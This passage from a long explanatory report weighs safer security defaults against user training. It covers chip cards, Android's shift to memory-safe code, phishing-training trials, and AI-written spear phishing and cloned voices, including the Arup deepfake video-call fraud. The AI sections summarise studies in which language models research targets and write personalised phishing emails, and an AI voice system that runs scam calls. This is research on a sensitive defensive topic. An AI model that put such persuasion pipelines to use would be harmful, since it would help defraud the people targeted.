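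They also went online, where a thief needs only the card number. Digital Transactions' *Remote Fraud Set To Dethrone Counterfeiting*, drawing on Federal Reserve data, attributes 44% of US card fraud in 2015 to counterfeit cards and 39% to stolen card numbers. Stolen card numbers accounted for more fraud than counterfeit cards in 2016, at $3.46 billion against $2.62 billion, with another $0.81 billion from lost or stolen cards and $0.60 billion of other kinds (Federal Reserve, 2018). Fraud on in-person payments fell from 12.2 to 9.3 cents per $100 spent, while fraud on remote payments rose from 15.5 to 18.7 cents.

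### Memory-safe languages in Android

A memory-safety flaw, such as Heartbleed, lets a program read or write parts of the computer's memory that it should leave alone. C and C++ rely on the programmer to prevent such flaws, whereas memory-safe languages such as Rust, Java and Kotlin prevent most of them automatically. Around 2019, Google's Android team began writing new code mostly in memory-safe languages. This changed the default for the programmers, and phone owners never see it.

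The team did not rewrite the old code, and Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities* (2024) explains why it did not need to. Most flaws sit in new or recently changed code, because people gradually find and fix the ones in old code. If flaws survive for λ years on average, the share still present after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

With λ = 2.5 years, about what Google sees in its own products, five-year-old code has e^(−2) of its original flaws, or about one in 7.4. An outside study of open-source software implies slower decay, with one in 3.4 left after five years and λ of about 4.1 years. At either rate, once programmers stop adding new memory-safety flaws, ordinary maintenance gradually reduces the old ones. In Google's simulation of a code base that doubles every six years and takes ten years to change languages, memory-safety flaws fell sharply even while the amount of unsafe code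 was still growing.

Android's record is close to the simulation. Memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Their number fell from 223 to a projected 36, according to Dark Reading's *Memory-Safe Code Adoption Has Made Android Safer* (2024). In November 2025, Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025) reported a share below 20% for the first time.

Vander Stoep also estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, based on one flaw found before release in about 5 million lines. Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 per million. An estimate from a single flaw is uncertain, and the Rust code is new enough that some of its flaws have not yet been found. But even if its flaw density were 100 times higher, it would still be 50 times lower than that of the C and C++ code.

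Earlier defences against these flaws brought continuing burdens, which Google lists as endless patching, protections that slow programs down, and automated testing that teams had to keep running. Rust was both safer and more convenient. Rust changes spent about 25% less time in review than C++ changes of similar size, and teams had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams chose which parts to write in Rust, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work. Rust's convenience still helps to explain why the shift to it lasted.

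Google's figures cover flaws rather than attacks, so they don't show what phone attackers did next, but they allow a rough check on whether other flaws replaced the missing ones. If the 223 memory-safety flaws in 2019 were 76% of the total, there were about 70 flaws of other kinds. If the 36 in 2024 were 24%, there were about 114 others. Other flaws rose by about 44 while memory-safety flaws fell by 187. Android grew over those years, and searchers may have looked harder at what remained, so not all of the 44 are substitutes. Google also argues that memory-safety flaws are more severe than others, easier to reach remotely and more likely to be exploited. If so, the flaws that declined were the ones most useful to attackers.

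The number of flaws found depends on how hard people look. Android's November 2026 updates alone fixed more than 200 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That is more than the 150 or so implied for all of 2024, although the monthly updates also cover chip makers' components, and it came as AI tools were finding flaws faster everywhere. The share of flaws that involve memory safety can fall even as the total number of flaws rises.

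### How long the changes took

| Change | Danger widely known | Change made | Wide effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall on in Windows XP | 2003 at the latest | August 2004 | Just under 70% of XP computers after more than a year |
| Macros blocked in Office | 1990s | 2022 | Macro campaigns rare by early 2023 |
| Chip cards in US shops | Before 2006, when Britain had largely switched | October 2015 | 80% of storefronts by June 2019 |
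| Memory-safe code in Android | Decades earlier | About 2019 | Under 20% of flaws by 2025 |

In three of the four cases, the longest wait came before anyone made the change. Macro attacks nearly disappeared within about a year of Microsoft blocking macros, but they had been a nuisance for more than two decades. Vendors hear immediately from customers whose spreadsheets stop working and rarely from those they have protected, so delaying is easier. The Blaster worm made delay embarrassing. This pattern is hard to plan around, because a safer default that would take only a year to spread may not be introduced until after a major attack.

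### The net benefit

*Displacement* means that attackers move to another method or target when one stops paying. Let L be the yearly loss that a method causes, r the share of it that hardening removes, and d the share of the removed loss that reappears elsewhere. The saving is

L × r × (1 − d).

If an attack method causes $100 million in losses a year, hardening removes 60% of that, and half of the removed loss reappears (d = 0.5), the saving is $30 million a year. The saving would be the full $60 million at d = 0 and nothing at d = 1. A d above 1 is possible if attackers find something more profitable than what they lost.

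The payment-card figures allow a rough calculation. If all US card fraud in 2015 is set at 100, counterfeiting was 44 and fraud using stolen card numbers was 39. According to the Federal Reserve, card fraud per dollar spent was nearly flat from 2015 to 2016, so the 2016 total was also about 100 after allowing for growth in spending. On that scale, counterfeiting fell by 9 to 35 in 2016, and card-number fraud rose by 7.2 to 46.2. That makes L = 44, r = 20% and d = 0.8, and the saving is 1.8, or less than 2% of all card fraud.

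Even this may overstate the saving. Lost-card fraud and the other categories rose by 1.8 over the same year, and counting that rise as displaced fraud too gives d = 1 and no saving. Because total fraud was flat, the calculation gives this result whether or not thieves switched to other kinds of fraud.

The calculation assumes that nothing would have changed without chips, which is doubtful because card fraud had been growing fast. According to the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018), the yearly number of fraudulent payments more than doubled between 2012 and 2015, going from 14.0 million to 30.4 million on credit cards and from 13.7 million to 28.7 million on debit cards. Suppose both kinds of fraud would have kept growing relative to spending without chips. The growth rates below are invented, but the rest follows from the Federal Reserve's figures.

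| Growth in 2016 without chips | L | r | d | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 44.0 | 20% | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 5% | 46.2 | 24% | 0.47 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 48.4 | 28% | 0.25 | 10.1 |

A modest change in the assumption moves d from 0.80 to 0.25 and multiplies the saving by more than five. Displacement is hard to measure mainly because d depends on what attackers would have done otherwise, which nobody observes. This uncertainty doesn't shrink as the defence spreads. Visa's 62% cut in counterfeiting would leave a net saving of 12% of the original loss if d were 0.80 and 47% if it were 0.25.

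Some displaced losses also don't show up in US card statistics. A gang that gives up on counterfeit cards might take over online accounts or work in another country instead. Displacement can change who bears the losses too. Online shops usually pay for card-number fraud, and they had no part in the decision about chips.

Shares can also mislead, because one file type's share rises when attackers use another less. In Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), PDFs carried 79% of QR-code phishing in April and 58% in June, while Word files' share rose to 40%. But the number of malicious PDFs with QR codes fell by more than 60% over those months, so for every 100 QR-code phishing messages in April there were at most about 55 in June. Word files carried at most 22 of those 55, and may have carried up to 21 of the 100 in April. The apparent switch from PDFs to Word may therefore be mostly a drop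 in PDFs.

### Futility or higher costs

Industry studies cited by SecurityWeek showed that online fraud and account takeovers had increased, but they cannot separate fraud displaced by chip cards from fraud that grew with online shopping. SecurityWeek wrote that chip cards had not deterred fraudsters, who had "simply shifted their focus" to online card fraud and other kinds. Many people draw a similar conclusion from cases like these, that hardening just moves crime around. Hardening would be futile only if d were close to 1 every time, and the card figures are consistent with that for 2016 only under the assumption least favourable to chips.

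The opposing argument is that attackers were already using the method they liked best, so forcing them to switch hurts them even if they stay in business. The macro case is the best support for it. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* describes criminals who had relied on predictable methods and now had to keep experimenting, with no reliable technique that everyone could adopt. Only some of the more sophisticated groups had the time and money to develop and test new ones. The argument's weakness is that the others copied these groups within weeks or months, so the whole trade soon benefited from their work.

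Blocking an attack method reduces losses even if attackers eventually make up for it with other methods. Suppose a block removes two-thirds of the losses from a method, and losses from substitutes rise steadily until they cancel that reduction after six months. Defenders still avoid about a sixth of a year's losses from the original method. They avoid more if they can block the substitutes as they appear, and each new block also makes attackers do more work.

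AI changes how much effort that work takes. In a summary of its yearly report on attacks, Microsoft (2026) reports its testers' view that AI creates no new class of attack but greatly reduces the effort of finding and exploiting existing routes. If switching becomes easy, d rises and the delay shrinks, which weakens the case for making attacks harder. The case weakens least where a safer default removes the flaws that attackers look for. For example, Android has fewer memory-safety flaws for an AI system to find each year, however easy the search becomes.

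Safer defaults protect least when attackers can replace the blocked technique with a conversation. Each of the later replacements for macros needed somebody to open, scan or paste something, and AI makes it easy to write messages that persuade people to do so. Microsoft's email figures for 2026 show no steady pattern that a single default could break. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that from July to September, QR-code phishing declined, phishing hidden behind CAPTCHA tests (the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors) recovered, and email phishing overall rose sharply at the end of the quarter.

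## What training and public warnings achieve

Defence against persuasive messages depends largely on whether people learn to recognise them. Employers mostly try to teach this through a yearly online security course and simulated phishing, in which the security team sends staff harmless imitations of real attacks during the year and records who clicks. Anyone who clicks usually lands on a page that explains the mistake. Security teams call this *embedded training*, and the theory behind it is that people learn best straight after an error.

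### The UC San Diego trial

The largest controlled test of both methods took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a Californian medical centre. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing sent to 19,789 employees. The medical centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw a training page, which used either text or questions and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just clicked on. The ten emails went out in different orders, so that a hard email in one month would not look like a failure of training.

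The yearly course was mandatory, so there was no control group. Ho and colleagues instead compared staff by how long ago they had finished it. Those who had finished within the past month clicked about as often as those who were overdue. This could mean that the course does nothing or that its benefit never fades. The second explanation is unlikely, because in the earlier experiments Ho and colleagues review, gains on security quizzes had disappeared after four or five months, and in one case after a single month.

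Embedded training had a small effect. The table gives the share of recipients who clicked, with the four trained groups averaged.

| Subject of the email | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
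| Change to vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| Average of all ten emails | 13.8% | 12.0% |

Trained employees clicked less often than untrained ones, by an average of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. With this many people, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the choice of email changed the click rate by 29 points. An attacker usually needs only one person to click. If ten employees receive an average email from the trial and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − (1 − 0.138)^10, or 77%, without training and 72% with it.

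In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to click each time, that figure would have been about 64%, so the clicks came from most of the workforce. This limits the reach of embedded training, which teaches only the people who click. In a typical month, nine out of ten employees received no training from it.

Most people who did reach a training page ignored it. Over half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and people completed only 24%. Boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to explain this, because people finished 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones.

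The most hopeful result is that the minority who finished a question-and-answer page were about 19% less likely to fall for a later email than people who received the same kind of page and left early. Finishing was voluntary, so the finishers may have been more careful people. Ho and colleagues reply that careful people should then also have done better after finishing a text page, but each additional text page someone completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. This argument has some force but isn't decisive, since answering every question takes more patience than scrolling to a button. Even if every employee finished the questions and gained the full 19%, a click rate of 13.8% would fall only to about 11%.

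### Why the studies disagree

Early research was much more encouraging. In laboratory studies at Carnegie Mellon University's CyLab, people who received embedded training made better decisions than people who received ordinary security notices, and they kept the knowledge for at least a week. *Lessons From a Real World Evaluation of Anti-Phishing Training* (Kumaraguru and Sheng, 2008) describes a later trial of the method with employees of a Portuguese company and reports that the laboratory findings held there too.

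Laboratory volunteers have agreed to pay attention, and in one study that Ho and colleagues cite, they spent 15 minutes on the training. The typical session at UC San Diego lasted a few seconds. Training can work on people who read it and still do little for employees who close the page. The Portuguese trial took place at work, but Ho and colleagues point out that it had no true control group, so the later emails may just have been easier to spot.

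*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 European companies through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated phishing email had to complete a short course before resuming normal work, and the success rate of the simulated attacks halved within six months. But the companies trained everybody, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The emails' success rates also ranged from zero to 36%, so a change in the mix of emails could have halved the average without anyone learning anything. Staff turnover and a long summer holiday affected the figures too. Compulsory training may be better than voluntary training, but this study's design cannot establish that.

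Some workplace training has backfired. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, ran a 15-month trial with 14,733 employees of a large company. Each received eight simulated phishing emails, and half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for one. That half clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 for the other half, and entered passwords or enabled macros 27% more often.

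A questionnaire suggested why. Among respondents who remembered the training page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is tentative.

In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in the records of 19,341 university employees. People who had clicked on one simulated email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, against 9% for those who had not. Most of that gap reflected lasting differences between people. After allowing for these, they estimate that clicking and seeing the lesson raised the chance of a further click by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the records can't separate the two effects. Pages that appealed to emotion or urged people to report suspicious emails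 seemed to largely remove the increase, while pages that marked up the clues in the email seemed to make it slightly larger.

A trial's result also depends on what the control group sees. In *Going Spear Phishing*, Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014) sent three emails over seven months to 1,359 employees of an organisation in Washington, DC. The first fooled 60% of them. Of those, 34% of the trained groups and 36% of the control group clicked on the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the control group had received a short notice that the first email was phishing, so the trial compared a lesson with a notice. Any benefit of being caught would appear in both groups, and the comparison could not detect it. Many employees also closed the lesson at once because they thought it was part of the attack.

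Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024) separated the two in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*. They sent three simulated phishing emails in six weeks to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company. Some of the people who fell for one saw a lesson. Others got an email the next morning, copied to their manager, saying that a second failure would mean compulsory training. The control group got no follow-up.

Among those fooled at least once, 15.0% of the control group clicked on all three emails, compared with 12.6% of those who saw the lesson and 6.6% of those who got the warning email. Lain and colleagues conclude that when training works, it works as a periodic reminder. But the email was also a threat, and the trial can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the reminder. The shares who entered their passwords all three times were 7.9%, 0.7% and 1.5% respectively, but these represent only ten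 people, one person and two people. Postponing the lesson to a quieter moment made no difference, and neither did rewarding reports with chocolates. Compulsory lessons for repeat offenders brought no significant improvement.

A reminder's benefit should fade with time, and the results at different intervals between emails fit that. Lain and colleagues tested people again within weeks and saw an improvement, while Caputo and colleagues waited about three months and saw none. Caputo and colleagues suggest that the effect disappears somewhere between 28 days, the interval in an earlier study, and their own longer gaps.

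*Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) tested courses taken in advance instead of lessons after a mistake. At an American financial technology firm, 12,049 employees took a course, half of them with added exercises, and 462 did not. Each then received one simulated phishing email. Trained staff clicked slightly more often than the others, but the untrained group was so small that the margin of error is nearly 3 percentage points either way, so the trial can't rule out a benefit as small as the one at UC San Diego. Trained staff did comparatively better on the hardest emails, but that comparison included fewer than 200 untrained people.

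| Trial | Staff | Untrained staff who clicked saw | Untrained click rate | Trained click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caputo and colleagues, second email | 813 | A notice that it was phishing | 36% | 34% |
| Lain and colleagues, 2019–20 | 14,733 | No lesson | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 | An error page | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Rozema and Davis | 12,511 | No lesson | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The disagreement between the four trials is small. In all four, training raised or lowered the click rate by no more than about two and a half percentage points. Differences between the emails affected click rates far more.

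### Public warnings

Governments, banks and consumer groups constantly warn the public about scams, but hardly anyone has measured the results, as Burke, Kieffer and colleagues (2021) note in *Can Educational Interventions Reduce Susceptibility to Financial Fraud?* They randomly assigned members of a representative sample of American adults to short online lessons about investment fraud, which made people less susceptible to it. In a shorter account of the same work, Burke, Perez-Arce and colleagues (2021) report that the initial effects decayed, but lasted at least three months when people also received a reminder. After six months, the reminded group was nine percentage points more likely than the control group to answer all five questions of a knowledge quiz correctly, according to the Schaeffer Center, a policy research centre at the University of Southern California.

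This is reasonable evidence that a brief lesson can teach people something and that one lesson isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about mass campaigns, because participants were given the lesson directly, while people can ignore a poster or a bank's email. The experiment also measured participants' survey answers rather than their losses.

People who catch more scams after training may also reject more genuine emails. *Spot the Scam* (2026) describes an experiment in which younger and older adults judged genuine and fraudulent emails before and after a lesson. Afterwards they were no better at telling the two apart, but they were more inclined to call emails scams. Suppose someone flags 60% of scams and 20% of genuine emails, then becomes more cautious without becoming more skilled. Under the standard model of such judgements, if they now flag 75% of scams, they will also flag about 34%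 of genuine emails. In an inbox with one scam per hundred messages, they would reject about 90 more genuine emails for each additional scam caught. That may be worthwhile for a request to move one's savings, but hardly for everyday email.

*ShieldUp!* (2025) reports that people who played the game of that name improved more at recognising scams than a control group or people who read general awareness material. Both the game and the reading material initially made people warier of some genuine offers, such as cashback, but this faded.

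### Warnings on the message, and reports from staff

A warning can also appear on the suspicious message itself, so people don't have to remember anything. In a 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, one-third of employees saw a short warning on simulated phishing emails, one-third saw a detailed warning, and the rest saw none. People without warnings clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 times for the short warning and 1,289 for the detailed one. The click rate was about 10% without warnings and between 3% and 4% with them, a much larger difference than any of the trials found for training. The detailed warning, which explained why the email looked suspicious, was not significantly more effective than the short one.

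Warnings from a real email filter would probably help less. The company put its warnings only on its own simulated emails, so employees could learn that a warning was never a false alarm. A real filter also flags genuine messages, and people get used to false alarms. Several people Caputo and colleagues interviewed expected this.

Warnings during a phone call have less support. *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) describes a simulated voice scam in which participants who received a single warning were slightly more suspicious than those who received none, but the difference was not statistically significant. With 60 participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect, so it does not establish whether these warnings work.

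Employees can also protect one another by reporting suspicious emails. In the same 15-month trial, Lain and colleagues gave staff a button for doing this. About 10% of the reports of a simulated email arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate from this that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would very probably arrive within five minutes. The security team could then delete the other copies.

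A company may need only one employee to report a phishing email, just as an attacker may need only one to click. Staff therefore don't all have to be good at spotting phishing, as long as a few are and they report it quickly.

Lain and colleagues also found that employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months, and that those who were told they had been right reported more. About two-thirds of reports were correct. Software sorted most of them, leaving the IT department to judge about one and a half emails a day for a reporting staff of about 21,000. In the last five months, the reports revealed 252 real phishing campaigns comprising 28,830 emails.

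Reports have to arrive before somebody clicks, though. Rozema and Davis found a median reporting time of 21 minutes. Of 17 emails that drew both reports and clicks, nine were reported before anyone clicked. The first report on those nine typically came about half an hour before the first click, so Rozema and Davis think companies would need to remove reported emails automatically to benefit. Training did not measurably improve the timing. Reporting also offers little protection against a message written for one person, because no colleague has a copy, and AI makes such messages cheap to produce.

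### Awareness inside institutions

The measurements so far concern what targeted people do. Publicity about an attack can also reach people who can change a system, as it did when the Blaster worm led Microsoft to switch on the Windows firewall. Researchers can't easily randomize which software companies or banks hear the news, the way they can randomize who sees a lesson, so the evidence for this second effect consists of individual cases. Nobody knows how often publicity leads to a change that would not have happened anyway. Trials of training and warnings don't measure this effect, so they probably understate the value of publicity.

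Awareness of a threat can also lead institutions to require more awareness training. The US health department recommends yearly training and monthly simulated phishing for medium and large healthcare organisations. Ho told the University of Chicago that insurers and regulators make almost every organisation run yearly training, and that these requirements are "probably not providing good value in their current form". Employers that stop training may therefore risk losing their insurance or breaking a rule, regardless of the trial results. Ho and colleagues would spend the money on technical measures instead, such as sign-in methods that don't work on fake sites.

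## AI-written phishing, cloned voices and fake video

The training trials sent the same few emails to hundreds or thousands of people. A language model can write a different email for each recipient, using public information about that person's job, colleagues and interests. It can write in languages the attacker doesn't speak and keep a conversation going after the first reply. Other AI systems can make *deepfakes* by copying a person's voice from a short recording or their face from video.

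Much of the usual advice on spotting fraud dates from a time when convincing fakes took skill to make. Spelling mistakes and odd phrasing were signs of fraud because many fraudsters wrote badly. A familiar voice was good evidence of who was calling because few people could imitate one.

### Personalised email

Spear phishing, which targets a particular person, used to be rare because somebody had to research each target. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) measured how much of that work AI could do. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and split them at random into four groups. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary scam email, 54% for an email by human phishing experts, 54% for emails that an AI system researched and wrote alone,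 and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct first.

Each group had only about 25 people, so with a measured rate of 54%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The trial therefore shows that AI was not far behind the experts, but not that it equalled them. The time and cost figures are firmer. Researching a target and writing the email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the AI system did both for about four cents.

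Two years later, a much larger trial targeted 7,741 staff of a German university during its regular phishing training (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). A program searched the web for each person's email address, condensed the results into a short profile, chose an invented sender to suit it, and wrote the email. For comparison, a researcher with phishing expertise wrote personal emails to 100 staff, spending seven minutes on each.

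| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 3,177 | 10.4% |
| Handwritten, personalised | 99 | 24.2% |
| AI, same for everyone | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Handwritten, same for everyone | 1,918 | 4.1% |

Czybik and colleagues give 10.0% in the first row because they divide by emails sent there and by emails delivered in the other rows. They conclude that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate. That estimate is probably too high, because most of the staff who received a standard email had no public information online, and such people may click less on everything. The researchers also sent standard emails to 600 staff who did have public information online, and about 6% of them clicked. The click rate for personalised emails was about 1.8 times that.

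Subject matter may explain part of the remaining gap. The personal emails were mostly conference invitations and offers to collaborate, while the standard ones were a password reset and a staff survey. At UC San Diego, the choice of email alone changed the click rate by 29 percentage points.

Other features of the trial lower the estimate. The university had warned staff a week earlier that phishing emails were coming, and the researchers used small open models that ran on a single graphics processor, far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The 24.2% rate for handwritten emails suggests how much room there was for improvement, although with 99 emails the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%.

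The two standard emails did about equally well, so fluent AI prose had no advantage over a fluent human template. Fluency matters most to criminals who could not write the template themselves. For everyone else, AI helps by making personalized emails cheap. The AI system's emails cost three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. The researcher's emails succeeded more than twice as often but took about 29 minutes of skilled work per click.

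More information about a target did not always help the attacker. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6.3% of the personal emails, compared with more than 12% for staff with shorter profiles. Czybik and colleagues found that the models paraphrased long profiles and included fewer concrete details in the emails. Extra details can also give an attacker away. According to *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), an AI-written message still has to fit the recipient's work and avoid details that expose the story as wrong or unusual.

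Weak personalisation can still make a phishing email look suspicious. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as more realistic and less suspicious than real phishing samples. Seven of the ten AI emails they found most suspicious were weakly personalised, compared with two of the ten they found least suspicious. Weak personalisation will become a less useful clue as attackers get better at researching their targets.

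The university's commercial filter also did poorly, flagging only one of their 3,949 emails when Czybik and colleagues tested it. (For the trial itself they had set the filter to let everything through.) AI may be better at catching phishing. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, how suspicious various emails were, and it caught 97% of 363 phishing emails without flagging any of 18 genuine ones. But 18 is too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged one genuine email in ten, too many for office use, would still have a 15% chance of passing that test.

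### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial service to clone the voices of 220 people from two short recordings of each. In one test, 304 listeners heard two clips and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were artificial. They mistook a clone for the person it imitated about 80% of the time. The typical listener matched two different people with similar voices only 11% of the time, so listeners weren't simply answering "same" to everything. In the other test, 300 listeners judged whether single clips were real or AI-generated, and they correctly identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices.

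The 80% figure is more relevant to fraud because someone who gets a call apparently from their boss is judging whether the caller is the boss, not whether the voice is synthetic.

*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) found that listeners were even worse at telling clones from real voices. Fifty listeners labelled 58% of clones and 62% of real voices as human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which may have removed useful clues. AI-generated voices that didn't copy a specific person were easier to detect, and a separate group of 50 listeners labelled 41% of them as human.

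Knowing the speaker may not help people much in detecting a cloned voice. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, review 12 listening studies, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one of them, students recognised a clone of a professor they knew as fake only 37% of the time. This result comes from a single voice, so it is weak evidence about familiar voices in general.

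Pauses, filler words and emotion used to suggest that a caller was human. Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, played 22 people the openings of 16 scam calls, half read by people and half by AI voices. Both versions contained the same scripted "uh"s and pauses. Listeners relied heavily on such cues and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The study is very small, with two human and two AI speakers, and people reading a scripted "um" may well sound artificial. Still, it shows that a fraudster can write these cues into a script.

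Practice doesn't reliably help people identify AI voices. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices, but the listeners got no better at identifying them.

An AI system can also conduct the whole call. Bhatti and colleagues describe ViKing, which researchers built from a language model, a speech generator and a telephone connection. In controlled experiments, it got a substantial share of people to give up sensitive information.

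### The Arup fraud

Arup is a London-based engineering and design firm with more than 18,000 employees. In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in its Hong Kong office received a message that appeared to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. According to the South China Morning Post, the sender wanted him to carry out a secret transaction.

Dezeen reports that the employee was suspicious until he joined a video call and saw what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues he recognised. A police superintendent told reporters that everyone else on the call was an impersonation the fraudsters had made from video and audio on YouTube (Hong Kong Free Press, 2024). Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million ($25.6 million) to five bank accounts in Hong Kong.

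He discovered the fraud when he raised it with headquarters. Police received a report on 29 January and had made no arrests by early February. They described the case publicly that month without naming the company, and Fortune (2024) and others named Arup in May. Hong Kong police said they had not seen a fake video conference used in this way before.

Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, later said that the criminals had not compromised any of its systems. In the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, he prefers the term "technology-enhanced social engineering". The fraud involved no software flaw or stolen password. The employee had noticed the warning sign in the first message and spoke to the sender face to face, which many people would consider a careful check. The check failed because the fraudsters had set up the call. If he had phoned the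 chief financial officer on a number from the company directory, he would probably have stopped the fraud before the first transfer.

### How often attackers get in this way

One spectacular case doesn't show how common these attacks are. Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, publishes yearly figures on how attackers first got in. In its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026), voice phishing accounted for 11% of the 2025 intrusions and email phishing for 6%, down from 14% a year earlier. Exploited software flaws were the most common route, at 32%. These shares cover only investigations in which Mandiant could identify the entry route, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. SecurityWeek reports that voice phishing accounted for 23% of intrusions into cloud services and email phishing for 15%.

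These figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't, and many of the callers were probably people. Kutscher (2026) writes in *M-Trends 2026* that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and that most successful intrusions resulted from ordinary human and systemic failures. Mandiant did see attackers use language models to personalise their approaches. Mandiant's clients are mostly organisations, so the data miss frauds against private individuals.

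Kutscher credits better automated controls for the fall in email phishing and describes attackers switching to the telephone, which would be the same kind of displacement that followed the macro block. Email's share could also have fallen because other kinds of intrusion grew, but if the number of email cases had stayed constant, total intrusions would have had to more than double to bring that share from 14% to 6%.

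Mandiant warns that interactive attacks get past automated controls more easily. A filter can inspect an email before anyone reads it, but a phone call reaches the employee directly, and the caller can answer objections. If AI makes such calls cheap, attackers will no longer need to save them for valuable targets.

### Sign-in that fake sites can't use

If people can't reliably spot fakes, defenders can instead limit the harm from being fooled. The best-developed example is *phishing-resistant sign-in*, which means logging in with a security key or a passkey. A security key is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. A passkey does the same job from the phone or computer itself.

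When someone registers with a website, their device creates a pair of linked numbers, gives one to the site and keeps the other secret. At each sign-in, the site sends a new random number, and the device signs it with the secret number. The browser ties the signature to the address of the site the person is visiting. A fake site has a different address, so the device finds no matching secret number, and the user types nothing that a thief could reuse. A persuasive email can still bring the user to the fake site, but the login fails there.

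Codes sent by text message lack this property, because a user can type the code into a fake site and the attacker can pass it to the real one within seconds. Google compared the methods in 2019, using attempts to hijack accounts on its own service:

| Extra step at sign-in | Mass phishing blocked | Targeted attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Code by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Prompt on a phone | 99% | 90% |
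| Security key | 100% | 100% |

The largest differences were in targeted attacks, which AI makes easier to carry out. The figures are old, and people who had bought a security key in 2019 were probably more careful than average. But the 100% figure for security keys follows from how the keys work, so it should be more reliable than the others.

Apple, Google and Microsoft all build passkeys into their systems. But an account with a passkey can still be phished if the site also accepts a weaker sign-in method, such as a password and a texted code. An attacker can send the victim to a fake page that asks for those instead. Counts of accounts with passkeys therefore overstate how many are safe from phishing.

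Attackers also bypass the login by stealing session cookies, the small files a website gives the browser after sign-in so that the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. Anyone who copies one, for example with malicious software on the user's computer, can continue the session without a password or a key. Kutscher describes attackers collecting these cookies, along with the long-lived tokens that let one online service act on a user's behalf in another.

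Attackers can also exploit help desks, which must restore access when employees lose their phones. Kutscher reports that groups have called IT help desks to bypass extra sign-in steps and reach companies' online services. The caller only has to convince one staff member that he is a locked-out colleague. Cloned voices make this easier, and passkeys may make it more attractive, since the reset becomes the easiest step left to attack. Companies can shorten sessions, tie them to one device, and require help-desk staff to confirm a reset through the employee's manager.

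Czybik and colleagues also prioritise technical limits on damage over user awareness. They recommend extra sign-in steps on all critical services, narrow access rights and divided networks, so that one click does not give an attacker access to the whole organisation.

Sender authentication lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, publish which servers may send its email, attach a digital signature to each message, and tell receiving systems to reject mail that fails the checks. This stops a stranger from sending email from the bank's exact address, but not from a similar-looking address or a hijacked account. Czybik and colleagues sent their emails from outside domains they controlled, and an attacker who does that can pass every check.

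### Checking payments by another route

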